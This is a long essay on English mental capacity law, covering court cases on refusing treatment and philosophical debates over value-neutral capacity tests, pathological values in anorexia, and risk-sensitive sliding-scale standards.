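Some unwise decisions are better evidence of incapacity than others. The 2007 Code of Practice treats repeated unwise decisions that expose someone to serious harm or exploitation, and single decisions that are obviously irrational or out of character, as reasons to look further, but not as proof that the person lacks capacity.

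A merely unwise choice shows that the person and the observer disagree. For example, a man who keeps smoking after a heart attack, and can recite the risks, values smoking more than his doctor does.

An observer who asks whether a choice is out of character is comparing it with the person's own history, so he is less likely to impose his own values. If someone who has avoided debt all his life borrows against his house within a week of making a new friend, he may be ill or under pressure, or may have misunderstood the loan. NICE, which issues health and social care guidance in England, warns that even a supporter the person has chosen to help them decide may exert undue influence. But people also change their minds and fall in love, and the Act does not require them to be consistent.

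A series of harmful choices may mean that someone is exploiting the person, or that the person has executive dysfunction, an impaired ability to plan, control impulses or act on what one understands. The person may also have stable preferences that other people dislike. Because capacity concerns one decision at one time, past choices are relevant to an assessment only if whatever caused them is also affecting the current decision.

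Some people cannot explain their choices. The functional test requires them to communicate a decision but not the reasons for it, so an unexplained refusal can be valid. It is hard for an assessor to tell whether someone has weighed information without hearing how they did it, but the assessor can still ask what an operation involves and what will happen without it. A man who answers correctly and adds "I just don't want it" has shown that he understands, even though he has given no reason. If he cannot answer even with help, the problem is his lack of understanding, whatever he decides.

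### C's leg

C, the Broadmoor patient in *Re C*, told his doctors that he would "rather die with two feet than live with one". According to *The Right to Choose* (1994), a commentary on the case, the surgeon put C's chance of surviving without amputation at 15% at best. The surgeon booked the operation anyway, hoping C would change his mind. C agreed only to the removal of dead tissue, which averted the immediate danger. But the hospital would not promise never to amputate, so C asked the High Court for an injunction.

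The surgeon, who had seen many patients refuse amputations, found nothing abnormal in C's state of mind and would not operate without his consent. C's own psychiatrist thought he was unable to decide. Mr Justice Thorpe rejected her evidence, partly because she had not heard that the danger had receded and because her belief that C was about to die had influenced her assessment. C's odds of survival had no bearing on whether he understood them, unless graver decisions require more capacity, which is a separate dispute.

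Thorpe found that C had understood and retained the information, and that "in his own way he believes it". The Independent's *Patient can refuse treatment* reported that his order prevented the hospital from amputating, then or in the future, without C's express written consent. C did not have to show that his decision was wise, and his survival does not show that it was, since about one in seven patients with a 15% chance of survival would live.

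The ruling was unusual for its time. *The Right to Choose* traces the line of cases back to 1989 and finds that the courts held every patient incapable except C, who had spent three decades in a psychiatric hospital. In *Re T*, the year before C's case, the Court of Appeal overrode the written refusal of a woman with no mental illness and apparently normal intelligence. It found that her mother, a Jehovah's Witness, had unduly influenced her.

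### Ms B's ventilator

The patient in the High Court case *Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust* (2002) was a 43-year-old former social worker and manager. In February 2001 a malformation of blood vessels in her spinal cord left her paralysed from the neck down and dependent on a ventilator. That spring she asked her doctors to switch the ventilator off. Two psychiatrists found that she had capacity, and the hospital agreed to give her three days to say goodbye to family and friends. Then one psychiatrist changed her report to say that Ms B lacked capacity, the other changed his to match, and the hospital cancelled the plan to switch off the ventilator.

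In August an independent psychiatrist found her competent. The hospital accepted this, but its doctors still would not switch off the ventilator. They offered rehabilitation, which she declined because it could not restore any movement. They also offered to reduce the ventilation over about three weeks, but she refused because she expected a slow and painful death without pain relief.

At the hearing, a consultant in spinal injuries accepted that Ms B was mentally competent but argued that she could not give *informed* consent until she had experienced rehabilitation and then life in the community, which might take two years. His 1984 research gave some support for caution. Several patients in it who had asked to die soon after their injuries later changed their minds and were grateful that doctors had ignored them. But nobody in that study had left hospital for home on a ventilator, as Ms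 B would have had to.

The judge, Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, thought the consultant's advice was probably excellent for most such patients but rejected it as a test of capacity. People often have to choose medical treatment without having experienced the results. If the consultant were right, Ms B could not have validly refused even rehabilitation without going through it first. His research gave her a reason to wait, because she might come to regret her decision, but people can make decisions they will regret.

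A psychiatrist, Dr Sensky, told the High Court that the doctors had started from Ms B's decision when they should have started from her competence. He suggested that doctors in such a deadlock ask whether the patient has different values from theirs or lacks information. More explanation may help a patient who lacks information, but not one who understands her prognosis and finds the life ahead of her intolerable. Butler-Sloss warned of "a benevolent paternalism" that overlooks the autonomy of severely disabled patients, and told doctors not to let strong disagreement cloud their judgment of capacity. She ruled that the trust had been treating Ms B unlawfully since August and said she would award a small sum in damages. She also told Ms B, diffidently, that she would have a lot to offer the community if she reconsidered.

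Stauch's *Comment on Re B* objected that the court had examined Ms B's reasons in detail, apparently as a precondition for finding her competent, which seemed to contradict earlier cases. The criticism is fair, because a patient whose reasons may be "non-existent" should not need good ones. But the trust was disputing Ms B's capacity, so the judge needed some evidence of how she thought, and she supplied it impressively. A less educated patient with the same wish might have found it harder to convince the court.

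### A life that sparkled

The woman in the King's College case, whom the court also called C, refused further dialysis for reasons that MacDonald expected to horrify many people. By her own account and her family's, she had lived for her looks, men, money and what she called her "sparkly" lifestyle. Within a year she had breast cancer, a long relationship ended, and she lost her home and business. She took an overdose that damaged her liver and kidneys, and then needed dialysis three times a week. Without it, she would probably die within five to ten days. One of her doctors put the chance of her kidneys recovering at 85 to 95%.

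Two psychiatrists thought she could not use or weigh her prognosis. They saw rigid thinking and an inability to imagine recovering, which they cautiously attributed to a personality disorder. A third psychiatrist thought she had capacity, but his report did not explain how he reached that view. The hospital therefore had the stronger expert evidence.

MacDonald also read her medical notes, which did not support the psychiatrists' belief that doctors had consistently reassured her. The day before one of her refusals, a doctor had told her that nobody could predict how long recovery would take or how much function would return. At other times she had acknowledged that she might recover but said she was "not prepared to wait for the possibility".

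The Court of Protection distinguished between being unable to weigh information, which counts towards incapacity, and weighing it but giving it no weight, which does not. The two can look identical to a clinician at the bedside, and it is open to dispute whether anyone can tell them apart without judging the patient's values. MacDonald relied partly on her other reasons, including pain, exhaustion and a fear of spending her life on dialysis. He also had evidence from her two elder daughters that the refusal fitted the values she had always held. This probably helped her, because a woman who had lived cautiously and then refused dialysis for the same reasons would have had the same right but less evidence to support it.

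MacDonald quoted Jackson's warning, from the case about JB's foot, not to "allow the tail of welfare to wag the dog of capacity". He was concerned that one psychiatrist had set the test too high by looking for a "balanced, nuanced, used and weighed position", a standard few people's decisions would meet. He called the case finely balanced, so it mattered that the hospital had the burden of proof. Even if he had found that the patient could not weigh the information, he would have struggled to say whether the cause was a personality disorder or just stubbornness. The hospital could not force dialysis on her, but her doctors could keep trying to persuade her.

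### Disagreement as a symptom

In the Court of Protection case *CT (Capacity), Re* (2025), Theis held that the first judge should not have required CT to understand his own mental impairments. CT was a man in his fifties with a childhood brain injury who had spent years moving between the street and hospital. When the proceedings began in 2024, he wanted to leave hospital and sleep rough again. According to the judgment, the professionals who assessed him split largely by occupation. The doctors found that he lacked capacity, and the social workers found that he had it. He later changed his mind about sleeping rough, telling an assessor, "I can't do anything without help."

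The charity Mind argued in writing that if assessors demand insight, "the person's agreement risks becoming a de facto requirement for capacity". Theis did not want to add to "the growing industry of checklists", but adapted one for assessors from the lawyers' submissions. It has ten points:

1. Apply the first three principles of the Act without discriminating against people with mental impairments.
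2. Avoid "pathologising disagreements", meaning treating someone's disagreement as a symptom. Avoid also the "protection imperative", the pull towards whichever finding would let professionals keep the person safe.
3. Establish whether the person can make the decision before asking about the impairment.
4. Base the assessment on evidence and the legal criteria, and do not let it depend, even implicitly, on whether the outcome seems unwise.
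5. Remember that insight is a clinical concept and capacity a legal one. Someone who lacks insight into their condition may still be able to decide.
6. Lack of insight may help to show that there is an impairment, but cannot settle the matter.
7. Apply the words of the Act without adding to them. Insight into one's impairment is not part of the test.
8. Identify the relevant information, including the nature of the decision, why it is needed and the likely effects of each choice.
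9. Share that information with the person and help them understand it. They do not have to identify it for themselves.
10. If lack of insight seems relevant, record what it means in this case and how it affects the person's ability to decide.

The ninth point is relevant to the Court of Protection's *London Borough of Camden v BW & Anor* (2026). BW was a 27-year-old autistic woman in supported accommodation who had spent time in prison and in psychiatric hospitals. In January 2026 Judge Hilder had to rule on whether BW had the capacity to decide whether to take aripiprazole, an antipsychotic she received by injection, and whether to share information about her care with her sister.

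An expert, Dr Sheehan, had interviewed BW, who wrote down her answers. Without the drug, she wrote, she got angry and sometimes hit people, which could lead to arrest and then "prison or mental hospital". That would be "horrible", and the drug made it less likely, but it had also stopped her periods, and she wanted a baby. Sheehan concluded that BW could make both decisions, but Hilder ruled that she could make neither. The council appealed, arguing that BW had capacity, while the Official Solicitor, acting on BW's behalf, argued that she lacked it. In June Mrs Justice Lieven rejected all the council's grounds.

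Sheehan had not asked BW about losing her home, although the staff there had said she would have to leave if she was aggressive to them again. He also had not explored with her how the lack of information would limit her sister's ability to speak up for her, or the likelihood that she would not be able to keep a baby. Lieven treated all of these as reasonably foreseeable consequences, which the Act makes part of the relevant information. The council argued that Hilder had penalised an unwise decision, but Lieven replied that Hilder had found BW did not understand the consequences.

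That distinction is sound, but the evidence for it looks thin about the medication. Sheehan's omission weakened his conclusion that BW had capacity, but it did not show that she would have failed to understand the risk of losing her home if he had told her about it. She could see that violence might put her in prison, so she could perhaps have seen this risk too. In the King's College case, MacDonald checked what doctors had told the patient before holding her beliefs against her. Hilder could have had someone explain the missing consequences to BW, though she had little time because the next injection was due.

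Hilder also had evidence from BW's carers and sister, and an earlier assessment, which nobody now challenged, had found that BW could not make decisions about her care. BW thought she needed nothing like the restrictive care she was receiving. This makes the ruling about her sister easier to defend, because someone who does not recognise how much care she needs may not see what she would lose without an advocate. Lieven was hearing an appeal, so she had to decide only whether Hilder's ruling was wrong or inadequately explained. In practice nobody overrode a refusal. BW had said two weeks before the ruling that she intended to have the next injection, and after the ruling she agreed to take the medication.

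### Refusing and demanding

A capable patient has a right to refuse treatment but no right to demand it. In *Townsend v Epsom and St Helier NHS Trust* (2026), Lord Justice Baker of the Court of Appeal restated the rules from *Burke* (2005). The doctor decides which treatments would benefit the patient overall and offers them. The patient may accept one or refuse them all, for irrational reasons or for none. If the patient wants a different treatment, the doctor should offer to arrange a second opinion but has no duty to provide treatment she thinks is clinically inappropriate.

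A man may refuse chemotherapy that would probably cure him, but he cannot insist on chemotherapy that his oncologist considers useless, even though both choices may be equally unwise. Others can respect his refusal simply by not treating him, and treating him without consent would be an assault. But meeting his demand would require his oncologist to act, and she has her own professional judgment and duties.

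Legally, Ms B was refusing treatment, even though somebody had to switch the ventilator off, because continuing the ventilation needed her consent. But she could not make any particular doctor switch it off. Butler-Sloss held that doctors who feel unable to carry out a capable patient's wishes must find others who will, and another hospital had already offered Ms B a bed on that basis.

The same limit applies when a patient lacks capacity. Robert Barnor, the patient in Townsend, was 68 and had never regained consciousness after a series of strokes. His doctors decided to stop dialysis, and his daughter asked for permission to take the matter to the Court of Protection. Theis refused, reasoning that a patient with capacity could not have compelled the doctors to continue and that a court deciding for Barnor could not do so either. The Court of Appeal agreed that the doctors could not be compelled,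 but held that a judge still had to rule on Barnor's best interests. Barnor died on the day of the new hearing, before a judge had ruled.

The limit also applies outside medicine. In a 2017 case about care services, also cited in Townsend, Lady Hale said that the court can choose only between the "available options", just as the person could. A woman with capacity may turn down every care home her council offers and go back to a damp flat with steep stairs, but she cannot make the council pay for a home it has declined to fund.

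## Whether capacity can be judged without judging the choice

In the King's College case, MacDonald had to work out whether C was unable to weigh her chance of recovery, or had weighed it and given it no weight. The law assumes that a judge can do this without approving or disapproving of what the patient cares about. That assumption rests on a short argument:

1. Capacity depends on how a person decides, not on what they decide.
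2. An assessor can judge how someone decides without judging the decision or the values behind it.
3. So an assessor need not share or approve of a person's values to find that they have capacity.

Philosophers call a test of this kind value-neutral. The legal scholar Cressida Auckland (2024) explains its appeal in *A Value-Neutral Understanding of Capacity* before rejecting it. People usually know better than officials what is good for them, and living by one's own values is part of living well. Doctors have no objective standard for deciding whether another year of life is worth a year of dialysis. Similar patients should also get similar results whoever assesses them, which is unlikely if assessors apply their own ideas of a good life.

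Auckland discusses an example from John Stuart Mill that shows how little a neutral test needs to cover. A man is about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. If he knows the danger and still wants to cross, she must let him. She has to find out what he knows, but she does not have to judge whether crossing is worth the risk.

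### A lorry at the traffic lights

The philosopher Natalie Banner (2012), in *Unreasonable reasons*, uses a similar scene to argue the opposite. Someone warns a man waiting at traffic lights that a lorry is speeding through the red signals. He evidently understands, and then steps out in front of it. Banner would conclude that he had failed to use the information, without needing to know anything about his reasoning, because a person who wants to live ought not to respond to such a warning that way. On her view, nobody can directly observe whether a person has used or weighed information, so an assessor has to judge whether it made the difference it should have made. That requires a view of what the information gave the person reason to do.

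A defender of neutrality can reply that the wish to live is the man's value, not the assessor's. If he wanted to die, he used the information well. So perhaps an assessor only needs to ask whether the decision follows from the person's own beliefs and values, whatever those are.

Banner answers that clinicians and courts do not stop there. She discusses two patients from the psychiatric literature. One has severe anorexia. He understands that a feeding tube could save his life and agrees that he may die without it, but he refuses it. The other is chronically depressed and needs surgery for an ovarian tumour. She can discuss the options but will not consent, because she does not mind whether she lives or dies. Both decisions fit what the patients care about, yet the clinicians who described the cases were reluctant to accept that either patient had capacity. In a 1995 case, a woman with a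 personality disorder was refusing to eat. She explained herself so lucidly that the judge treated her self-awareness as a reason to doubt that she had made a true choice.

According to Banner, assessors judge a patient's beliefs, values and emotions. One woman refused an emergency caesarean because she denied being pregnant. Another refused a hysterectomy because she wanted children and believed she had none, although she had two adult children. If an anorexic patient's decision is faulty, the fault lies in his values. A depressed patient feels too little about her own death, while someone with a phobia may panic so much that they can consider nothing else.

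The examples about beliefs are little threat to neutrality, since an assessor can check whether a woman has children without taking a view on how she should live. The other examples are more troubling, but the clinicians' reluctance is only evidence of what they think, and a defender of neutrality could say they should overcome it. The lorry example does show that nobody can apply the words "use or weigh" without some idea of how information bears on a choice. That alone doesn't show that assessors must judge which values a patient may hold. Banner asks only for reasonable connections between what a patient hears, believes, values and decides, without proposing a list of acceptable values. She wants assessors to admit that they are judging those connections.

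A questionnaire cannot replace the judgement either. The best-known one, the MacCAT-T, is a structured interview that scores how well patients understand information, apply it to themselves, reason with it and express a choice. Different interviewers tend to give similar scores, but Banner points out that developers calibrate such tools against the opinions of expert clinicians.

### Mr Blythe's investments

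A year later, in *'Radical Interpretation' and the Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity*, Banner and the psychiatrist Szmukler (2013) tried to explain how an assessor could examine someone's values without simply imposing his own. They borrowed an idea from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who asked how anyone could begin to understand a speaker of an unknown language. Davidson thought the listener would have to assume that the speaker's beliefs mostly fit together (coherence) and are mostly true (correspondence), an assumption he called the principle of charity. The speaker can still be wrong or muddled about plenty of things, but the listener can recognise a mistake only against a background of beliefs that make sense.

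An assessor who follows this advice asks how a belief connects with the rest of what the person believes, values and does, rather than how bizarre it is. Banner and Szmukler apply this approach to Mr Blythe, a composite of several real patients. He is a normally cautious financial adviser of 52 who has been elated and irritable for three months. He has flown to New York to watch a dancer, put down a deposit on a Jaguar he does not need, and telephoned clients at one in the morning with investment ideas. His wife has locked him out. He refuses psychiatric treatment because he believes a stay in hospital would ruin him just as he is about to succeed.

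Taken one at a time, Blythe's answers are reasonable. His trade rewards confidence and risk-taking, and he might well lose his job by being in hospital. The wider inquiry raises doubts. A partner at his firm says that his investment record is modest at best and that he is unlikely to be promoted. Blythe cannot explain why he should now do brilliantly, has no plan in case he fails, and will not discuss what losing his wife would mean, though he calls her his only friend. Banner and Szmukler find problems with both coherence and correspondence, which they think may mean he lacks capacity to decide about treatment, but they do not give a final verdict.

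Their method can work in a patient's favour, because an assessor who learns someone's history will sometimes find a good reason for a belief that looked like a symptom. But the assessor still has a lot to decide. A banker who suddenly gives everything up to become a monk also breaks with his past, may hurt his family, and probably has no contingency plan. He could explain the change by his new faith, and the assessor would then have to judge whether that explanation was good enough.

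Many assessments of capacity don't raise the problem of neutrality. In a study that Szmukler worked on, 60% of the newly admitted psychiatric patients who were judged to lack capacity plainly did not understand the proposed treatment, could not retain the information or could not make a choice.

### Two refusals

People with anorexia nervosa intensely fear gaining weight and restrict what they eat, sometimes until they die. Many can discuss this very well. The philosopher Samuel Director's *Of Blood Transfusions and Feeding Tubes* (2021) collects results from interviews by the psychiatrist Jacinta Tan and her colleagues, whose patients had median MacCAT-T scores of 6 out of 6 for understanding and 6 out of 8 for reasoning. One patient said, "I wasn't really bothered about dying, as long as I died thin." Some patients do fail an ordinary test of capacity. Another told the interviewers that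 she was in no danger because "you have to be really thin to die, and I'm fat". A larger study by Isis Elzakkers and colleagues, discussed in the philosopher Aleksy Tarasenko-Struc's *The Thin End of the Wedge?*, found impaired decision-making in 24 of 70 patients, and more of it at lower body weights. The researchers did not doubt the capacity of the other 46.

Director compares an anorexic patient like these with a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a life-saving blood transfusion because she believes God forbids it. Both understand that they will die. Most people think doctors must respect the Witness's refusal but may feed the anorexic patient by force. Director argues that there is no good reason to treat them differently. Every reason he considers either applies to the Witness too or would invalidate a great many ordinary decisions. For instance, if false beliefs made a refusal invalid,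 anyone who thought the Witness's religion false would have to ignore her refusal too. He concludes that some anorexic patients can validly refuse food even if they will die, though he would not want clinicians to act on this immediately.

Under English law, a Jehovah's Witness with a healthy mind cannot lack the capacity to refuse a blood transfusion, because the Mental Capacity Act requires an impairment. But even if she had depression, most people would still respect a refusal she had planned for twenty years, provided the depression was not what made her refuse, so they seem to care about the source of the refusal.

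### Cause

Tan and her colleagues call values "pathological" when they come from a mental disorder and not from the person. There is evidence that some values depend on the illness. *Emotion and Value in the Evaluation of Medical Decision-Making Capacity*, a 2016 review, notes that patients with anorexia are likely to stop overvaluing thinness as the illness fades. One patient whom Director quotes said that at a low weight the illness took up "like, 99 percent of my head", and that her real self grew stronger as she gained weight. By contrast, a Jehovah's Witness's faith does not usually weaken when her blood count recovers.

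Director replies with two invented cases about Keith. In the first, someone gives Keith a pill that fills him with an inescapable desire to kill himself, and Director agrees that others may stop him. In the second, Keith takes pills for anxiety, knowing that after some years they may give him a strong but resistible desire to kill himself, and eventually they do. Director thinks nobody may stop him in this case. He infers that whether others may intervene depends on whether Keith has lost control, not on whether his desire came from outside.

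The comparison changes two things at once, since in the second case Keith also accepted the risk. If someone had secretly given him the pill that produces the resistible desire, many people would want to let the drug wear off before accepting his decision, even though he could have resisted the desire all along. Anorexia looks more like this case, because people do not knowingly choose it. So the origin of a value may matter even when the person keeps some control.

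Establishing the origin is much harder. Tarasenko-Struc imagines a woman of 34, E, who idolised her thin mother from adolescence and might have organised her life around thinness without any illness. The philosopher Amanda Evans, in *Medical Paternalism, Anorexia Nervosa, and the Problem of Pathological Values*, observes that "pathological" is itself psychiatry's label, so psychiatrists cannot simply cite it to settle a dispute with a patient. The reasoning can easily become circular. If a patient's refusal of food is attributed to her illness and therefore does not count, no patient with the diagnosis could ever refuse. *Anorexia and the capacity to make decisions about nutritional intake* (Open Justice Court of Protection, 2024) reports that an observer at a Court of Protection hearing about a woman called Pam suspected something like this. The psychiatrists had struggled to show why Pam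 lacked capacity, and she had put her own case eloquently. The article answers that anorexia can profoundly affect someone's thinking about food while leaving the rest of her thinking relatively intact. That is plausible and explains why eloquence is not decisive, but a court still needs evidence that this has happened to the woman in front of it.

### Stability, endorsement and coherence

An assessor might avoid asking where a patient's values come from by asking whether they are stable. Director says that anorexic values are remarkably stable, but he also quotes patients who describe "a constant battle" between two parts of themselves. Tarasenko-Struc points out that these patients had accepted treatment, and people who refuse it may be less torn. But stability is a poor guide to capacity. JB kept changing her mind about her foot for weeks, yet she had capacity. A person who converted last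 month has the same right to refuse blood as someone born into the faith.

Another possible test is whether the patient endorses the value on reflection. This works well for J, a young swimmer in Tarasenko-Struc's paper, who experiences his anorexia as an alien force and only sometimes persuades himself that he wants to be thin. Feeding him would serve what he cares about most. The test does not work for E. When her doctor warns her that she will die within a year without therapy, she says she cannot imagine life without her illness. The test may also be too easy to pass. Ayob (2019), in *Delusions and Personal Autonomy*, describes people who, when they are well again, do not disown the values and experiences that guided them during psychosis.

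Banner and Szmukler's approach suggests looking at how well the value fits the rest of a person's life. The evidence on anorexia is mixed. In *How well does Anorexia Nervosa fit with personal values?*, an exploratory study of patients, eight participants described anorexia as an expression of their principles, and seven described it as sabotaging their values. E gave up tennis, travel and her friends to be thin, so an assessor would have found plenty of conflict early in her illness. By 34 she has little left for thinness to conflict with. A test of coherence would therefore protect her at the beginning but not after the illness had taken over, which seems the wrong way round. The test might also fail a recent convert to the Jehovah's Witnesses, while a lifelong Witness would pass it easily.

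Some patients treated against their will later say that they needed the treatment, which is a reason to hope that treatment will do good. In Ms B's case, the consultant made a similar point about patients who had asked to die, but the court did not accept it as a test of capacity.

### Judging the ability and not the value

Harcarik, Kim and Millum (2024), in *The ability to value*, seek a way to consider a patient's values without grading them. Assessors would ask whether the patient has values at all, can access them, can reason with them and can act on the result. Banner's depressed patient might fail because nothing matters to her. A patient in hospital longed to eat the melon her mother brought, but her hands shook and she could not, so she might fail on the last question. A man who wants surgeons to remove a healthy leg because it feels alien to him might pass, however odd his wish.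 Assessors would not have to decide whether being thin or having two legs is worthwhile.

*Problems of Control*, a 2018 paper on mental incapacity tests, finds that judges have pointed to compulsion, or to a fear of weight gain that overpowers other thoughts, to explain why a patient with anorexia cannot decide.

Harcarik and colleagues also require that the impairment be substantial and that some dysfunction of the mind or brain explain it. They include the second condition chiefly to keep clinicians from mistaking values they dislike for an inability to value. They concede the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum's objection that a new criterion needs evidence that it picks out the right people and that different assessors would agree, and they don't have that evidence yet.

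The proposal probably covers many of the patients who trouble clinicians, but it does not cover E. She has values, knows what they are, reasons from them and acts on them, so under this test she may refuse food for the same reason the Witness may refuse blood. Anyone who thinks E lacks capacity and the Witness has it must either show that illness produced E's value and explain why that deprives her of capacity, or judge that thinness is not worth dying for.

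Doctors may be able to feed E without claiming that she cannot decide. Auckland explains that under the Mental Health Act they may treat a detained patient's mental disorder without her consent even if she has capacity, and that this can include force-feeding. They could not use the same power to give a Jehovah's Witness blood after a car crash, because the transfusion would not treat a mental disorder. Whether the state should be able to treat people with capacity without their consent is a separate question, but using the Act is at least more candid than stretching the meaning of "weigh" to find that E lacks capacity.

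### Neutrality as a discipline

An assessor who cannot be perfectly neutral can still try to be more neutral, just as a judge with political opinions can try to keep them out of a verdict. It helps to imagine that the same thinking had led the patient to the answer the doctors wanted. If Banner's depressed patient had agreed to surgery with the same indifference, the surgeon would probably have operated. But if her indifference makes her unable to refuse, she is also unable to consent, so an assessor who would have accepted her agreement is judging her choice.

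This exercise detects only one kind of bias. It could miss the bias of an assessor who thinks that all religious people reason badly, if he applies that view equally to those who accept treatment and those who refuse it. Banner and Szmukler would also warn assessors against believing that they had removed the influence of their own outlook. They think it better to acknowledge that influence openly.

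Auckland goes further in *Values and disorder in mental capacity law*, the book to which her chapter belongs, calling the present law a "façade" behind which assessors judge people's values without proper scrutiny. If the official question is only whether a patient can weigh information, an assessor who disapproves of her values can write that she cannot weigh it, and her lawyer has nothing definite to challenge. Auckland wants the test to give values an explicit role. Freyenhagen and O'Shea, in *Hidden Substance*, worry about the opposite mistake, arguing that neutral accounts count some people as autonomous even though depression, anorexia or schizophrenia has damaged their ability to evaluate anything.

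If the test is to include values, someone has to choose them. In *Autonomy's Substance*, Freyenhagen proposes asking whether reasonable people could accept the values that a test implies. Most reasonable people would agree that being thin is not worth dying for. Most would probably also agree, speaking for themselves, that avoiding a transfusion is not worth dying for, and by that standard the Witness would lack capacity. They might add that nobody should impose this view on her, because they would want the same protection for their own convictions. But E can ask for that protection too, unless her illness makes the difference, which returns the argument to the question of cause. Putting values into the statute would not settle the hard case, and it would expose other people with unusual values to the majority's view of what is unreasonable.

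Requiring assessors to state their value judgements in their reports is more modest and seems more promising. Suppose a psychiatrist writes that a patient gives thinness far more weight than she did before she fell ill, and that this weight rises and falls with her body mass. Her family can say whether that is true, and another expert can examine the records. If he writes only that she "cannot weigh" the information, they have much less to test. Banner and Szmukler suggest checking such judgements with colleagues, people who know the patient and, if necessary, a court. They also mention Freyenhagen and O'Shea's proposal that people with mental disorders help oversee how assessors make these judgements. All this may take several interviews, which an emergency department cannot easily provide.

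## Whether riskier decisions should need more capacity

A psychiatrist will probably spend longer assessing a patient whose decision could kill him, and few people would object. Requiring that patient to show greater ability than he would need for a minor decision is more controversial. Lord Donaldson seemed to support this requirement in *Re T*, the 1992 case about a refused blood transfusion. He thought doctors should consider whether a patient's capacity matched the gravity of his decision: "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required."

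Bioethicists call this idea a sliding scale. *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* (Berens and Kim, 2022), a review of 41 publications, traces the debate to a 1984 article by the ethicist James Drane. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock then defended the sliding scale at length. On their view, a patient needs little ability to choose between two equally good antibiotics but much more to decide whether to stop life-sustaining treatment.

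Buchanan and Brock thought a sliding scale balances self-determination against well-being better than a fixed standard. A fixed standard high enough for heart surgery might stop many people with mild dementia from choosing their own lunch, while one low enough for lunch would let people refuse heart surgery with little idea of what it was. But heart surgery is harder to understand than lunch as well as more dangerous, so this comparison supports tying the standard to risk less strongly than it seems to.

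### More information, more care or more ability

People who agree with Donaldson's remark may mean that more serious decisions involve more information, or that such decisions deserve more careful assessment. Supporters of the sliding scale mean that more serious decisions require greater ability.

Riskier decisions often do require a person to understand more. A patient considering heart surgery has more consequences to understand than one considering a flu jab, so he has to do more to pass the functional test even if nobody raises the standard. Several critics of the sliding scale, including the philosopher Mark Wicclair, think this explains why it seems attractive. But some grave decisions are simple. Ms B had to understand that she would die if her doctors switched off the ventilator. Choosing between two mortgages involves far more information, though much less is at stake. Complexity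 therefore cannot explain all of the scale's appeal, as Parker, another critic, accepts.

The claim that riskier decisions need more careful assessment is the easiest to accept. Simon Opher, a GP and MP, told a Commons committee in February 2025 that some of his capacity assessments took five minutes, while one took about 90 because he needed to know whether the patient really understood (Hansard, *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill (Fourteenth sitting)*, 2025). He applied the same threshold in all of them. Spending more time does not favour a finding of either capacity or incapacity, since a long interview may reveal abilities that a short one would have missed.

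Some philosophers think that before accepting a dangerous choice, an assessor should not only take more time but also be more certain that the patient has capacity. Berens and Kim found that 22 of the 41 publications linked the required ability itself to risk, 12 linked only the required evidence or certainty, and 7 linked neither. Unlike a longer interview, a demand for more certainty is not neutral, because any remaining doubt counts against the patient.

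Requiring more certainty about a patient's ability differs in principle from requiring more ability, though some authors doubt that the two differ in practice. If a perfect test could show exactly what a patient understands and how well he reasons, anyone who wanted only more certainty would have no further reason to consider the stakes. A supporter of the sliding scale would still want a higher score for a more dangerous decision. Real assessors have no such test, so a doctor who says "I'm not sure he understands this well enough" could be asking for more certainty or for more ability.

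Many clinicians seem to adjust the standard to the risk. In *Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study of psychiatrists in three jurisdictions, several described raising the threshold as the risk rose. One case concerned a woman with anorexia who had trouble swallowing. An assessor found that she lacked the capacity to decide what to eat. Then a speech and language therapist explained that certain foods were less likely to choke her than the staff had thought, and a psychiatrist found that she had capacity. This looks like a sliding scale, but a different person made the second assessment. The woman may also have thought all along that the risk was small, in which case the therapist's advice showed that she understood it better than the first assessor did.

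### Able to accept but not to refuse

Wicclair pointed out an awkward consequence of the sliding scale. Suppose a man with mild dementia has a serious infection that antibiotics would almost certainly cure. Accepting them is safe, so he needs little decision-making ability to accept, but refusing them could kill him, so he needs much more to refuse. If his ability lies in between, he has the capacity to accept the antibiotics but not to refuse them, and his doctor will act on his answer only if he agrees with her.

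Graber thinks the idea of such a capacity makes no sense, and Lawlor argues that even if it does make sense, it leads to assessments in bad faith. Berens and Kim found that authors discussed this objection more than any other. Eleven publications raised it and fifteen responded to it, but defenders of the sliding scale disagreed about how to answer it.

Buchanan and Brock accepted that, as a consequence, a patient who is competent to consent is not necessarily competent to refuse. Brock later added that consenting and refusing are separate decisions, which people reach by different reasoning. That is hard to reconcile with English law, which requires a patient to understand the foreseeable consequences of deciding either way. The man with the infection has to understand the same facts whether he consents or refuses, and he has to think about both options before choosing one.

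Other defenders apply the difference earlier, when a doctor decides whether to assess capacity. Brudney and Siegler argue that a greater risk gives her more reason to think about a patient's capacity, so she may reasonably check it when he refuses a treatment and not when he accepts it. Den Hartogh adds that if she finds that he lacks the capacity to refuse, he also lacks the capacity to consent. The man would then receive antibiotics because they were in his best interests, even if he changed his mind and agreed to them.

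This answer removes the contradiction, but patients who agree without understanding may escape notice. Also, if accepting and refusing must require the same level of ability, the danger of refusing raises the level a patient needs in order to accept. Others would then decide for some people who could have consented to a simple treatment themselves, though most of these people would probably get the same treatment.

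Wicclair also thought that a sliding scale makes it trivial to promise that doctors will never override a capable patient. If doctors can raise the standard whenever they think a choice is too dangerous, they can override anyone they like by finding them incapable, and still keep the promise. Brock replied that this would be true only if assessors had no other criteria for incompetence. The reply is fair as far as it goes, because assessors do have to examine the patient's abilities. But Parker complains that supporters of the sliding scale hardly ever explain what a higher standard would look like, so nobody can tell when an assessor has set it too high. Den Hartogh makes a similar complaint about supporters of a fixed standard, who have to say where it should lie and why.

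Part of the disagreement is about what "capacity" means. Berens and Kim identified 12 publications that treated a patient's capacity and his authority to decide as one question, and all of them supported a sliding scale. None of the seven that treated these as two questions did. The law can demand better eyesight of lorry drivers than of car drivers, even though a man's eyesight is the same in either vehicle. Similarly, people who use "capacity" to mean the patient's ability, which is like the eyesight, will think the stakes irrelevant to it, while those who use it to mean his authority to decide, which is like the licence, will expect the stakes to matter.

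### Whether the 2005 Act allows a higher threshold

In English law, a person's capacity normally determines who makes the decision. But section 3 of the Mental Capacity Act describes only abilities, and neither it nor section 2 sets a higher standard when more is at stake.

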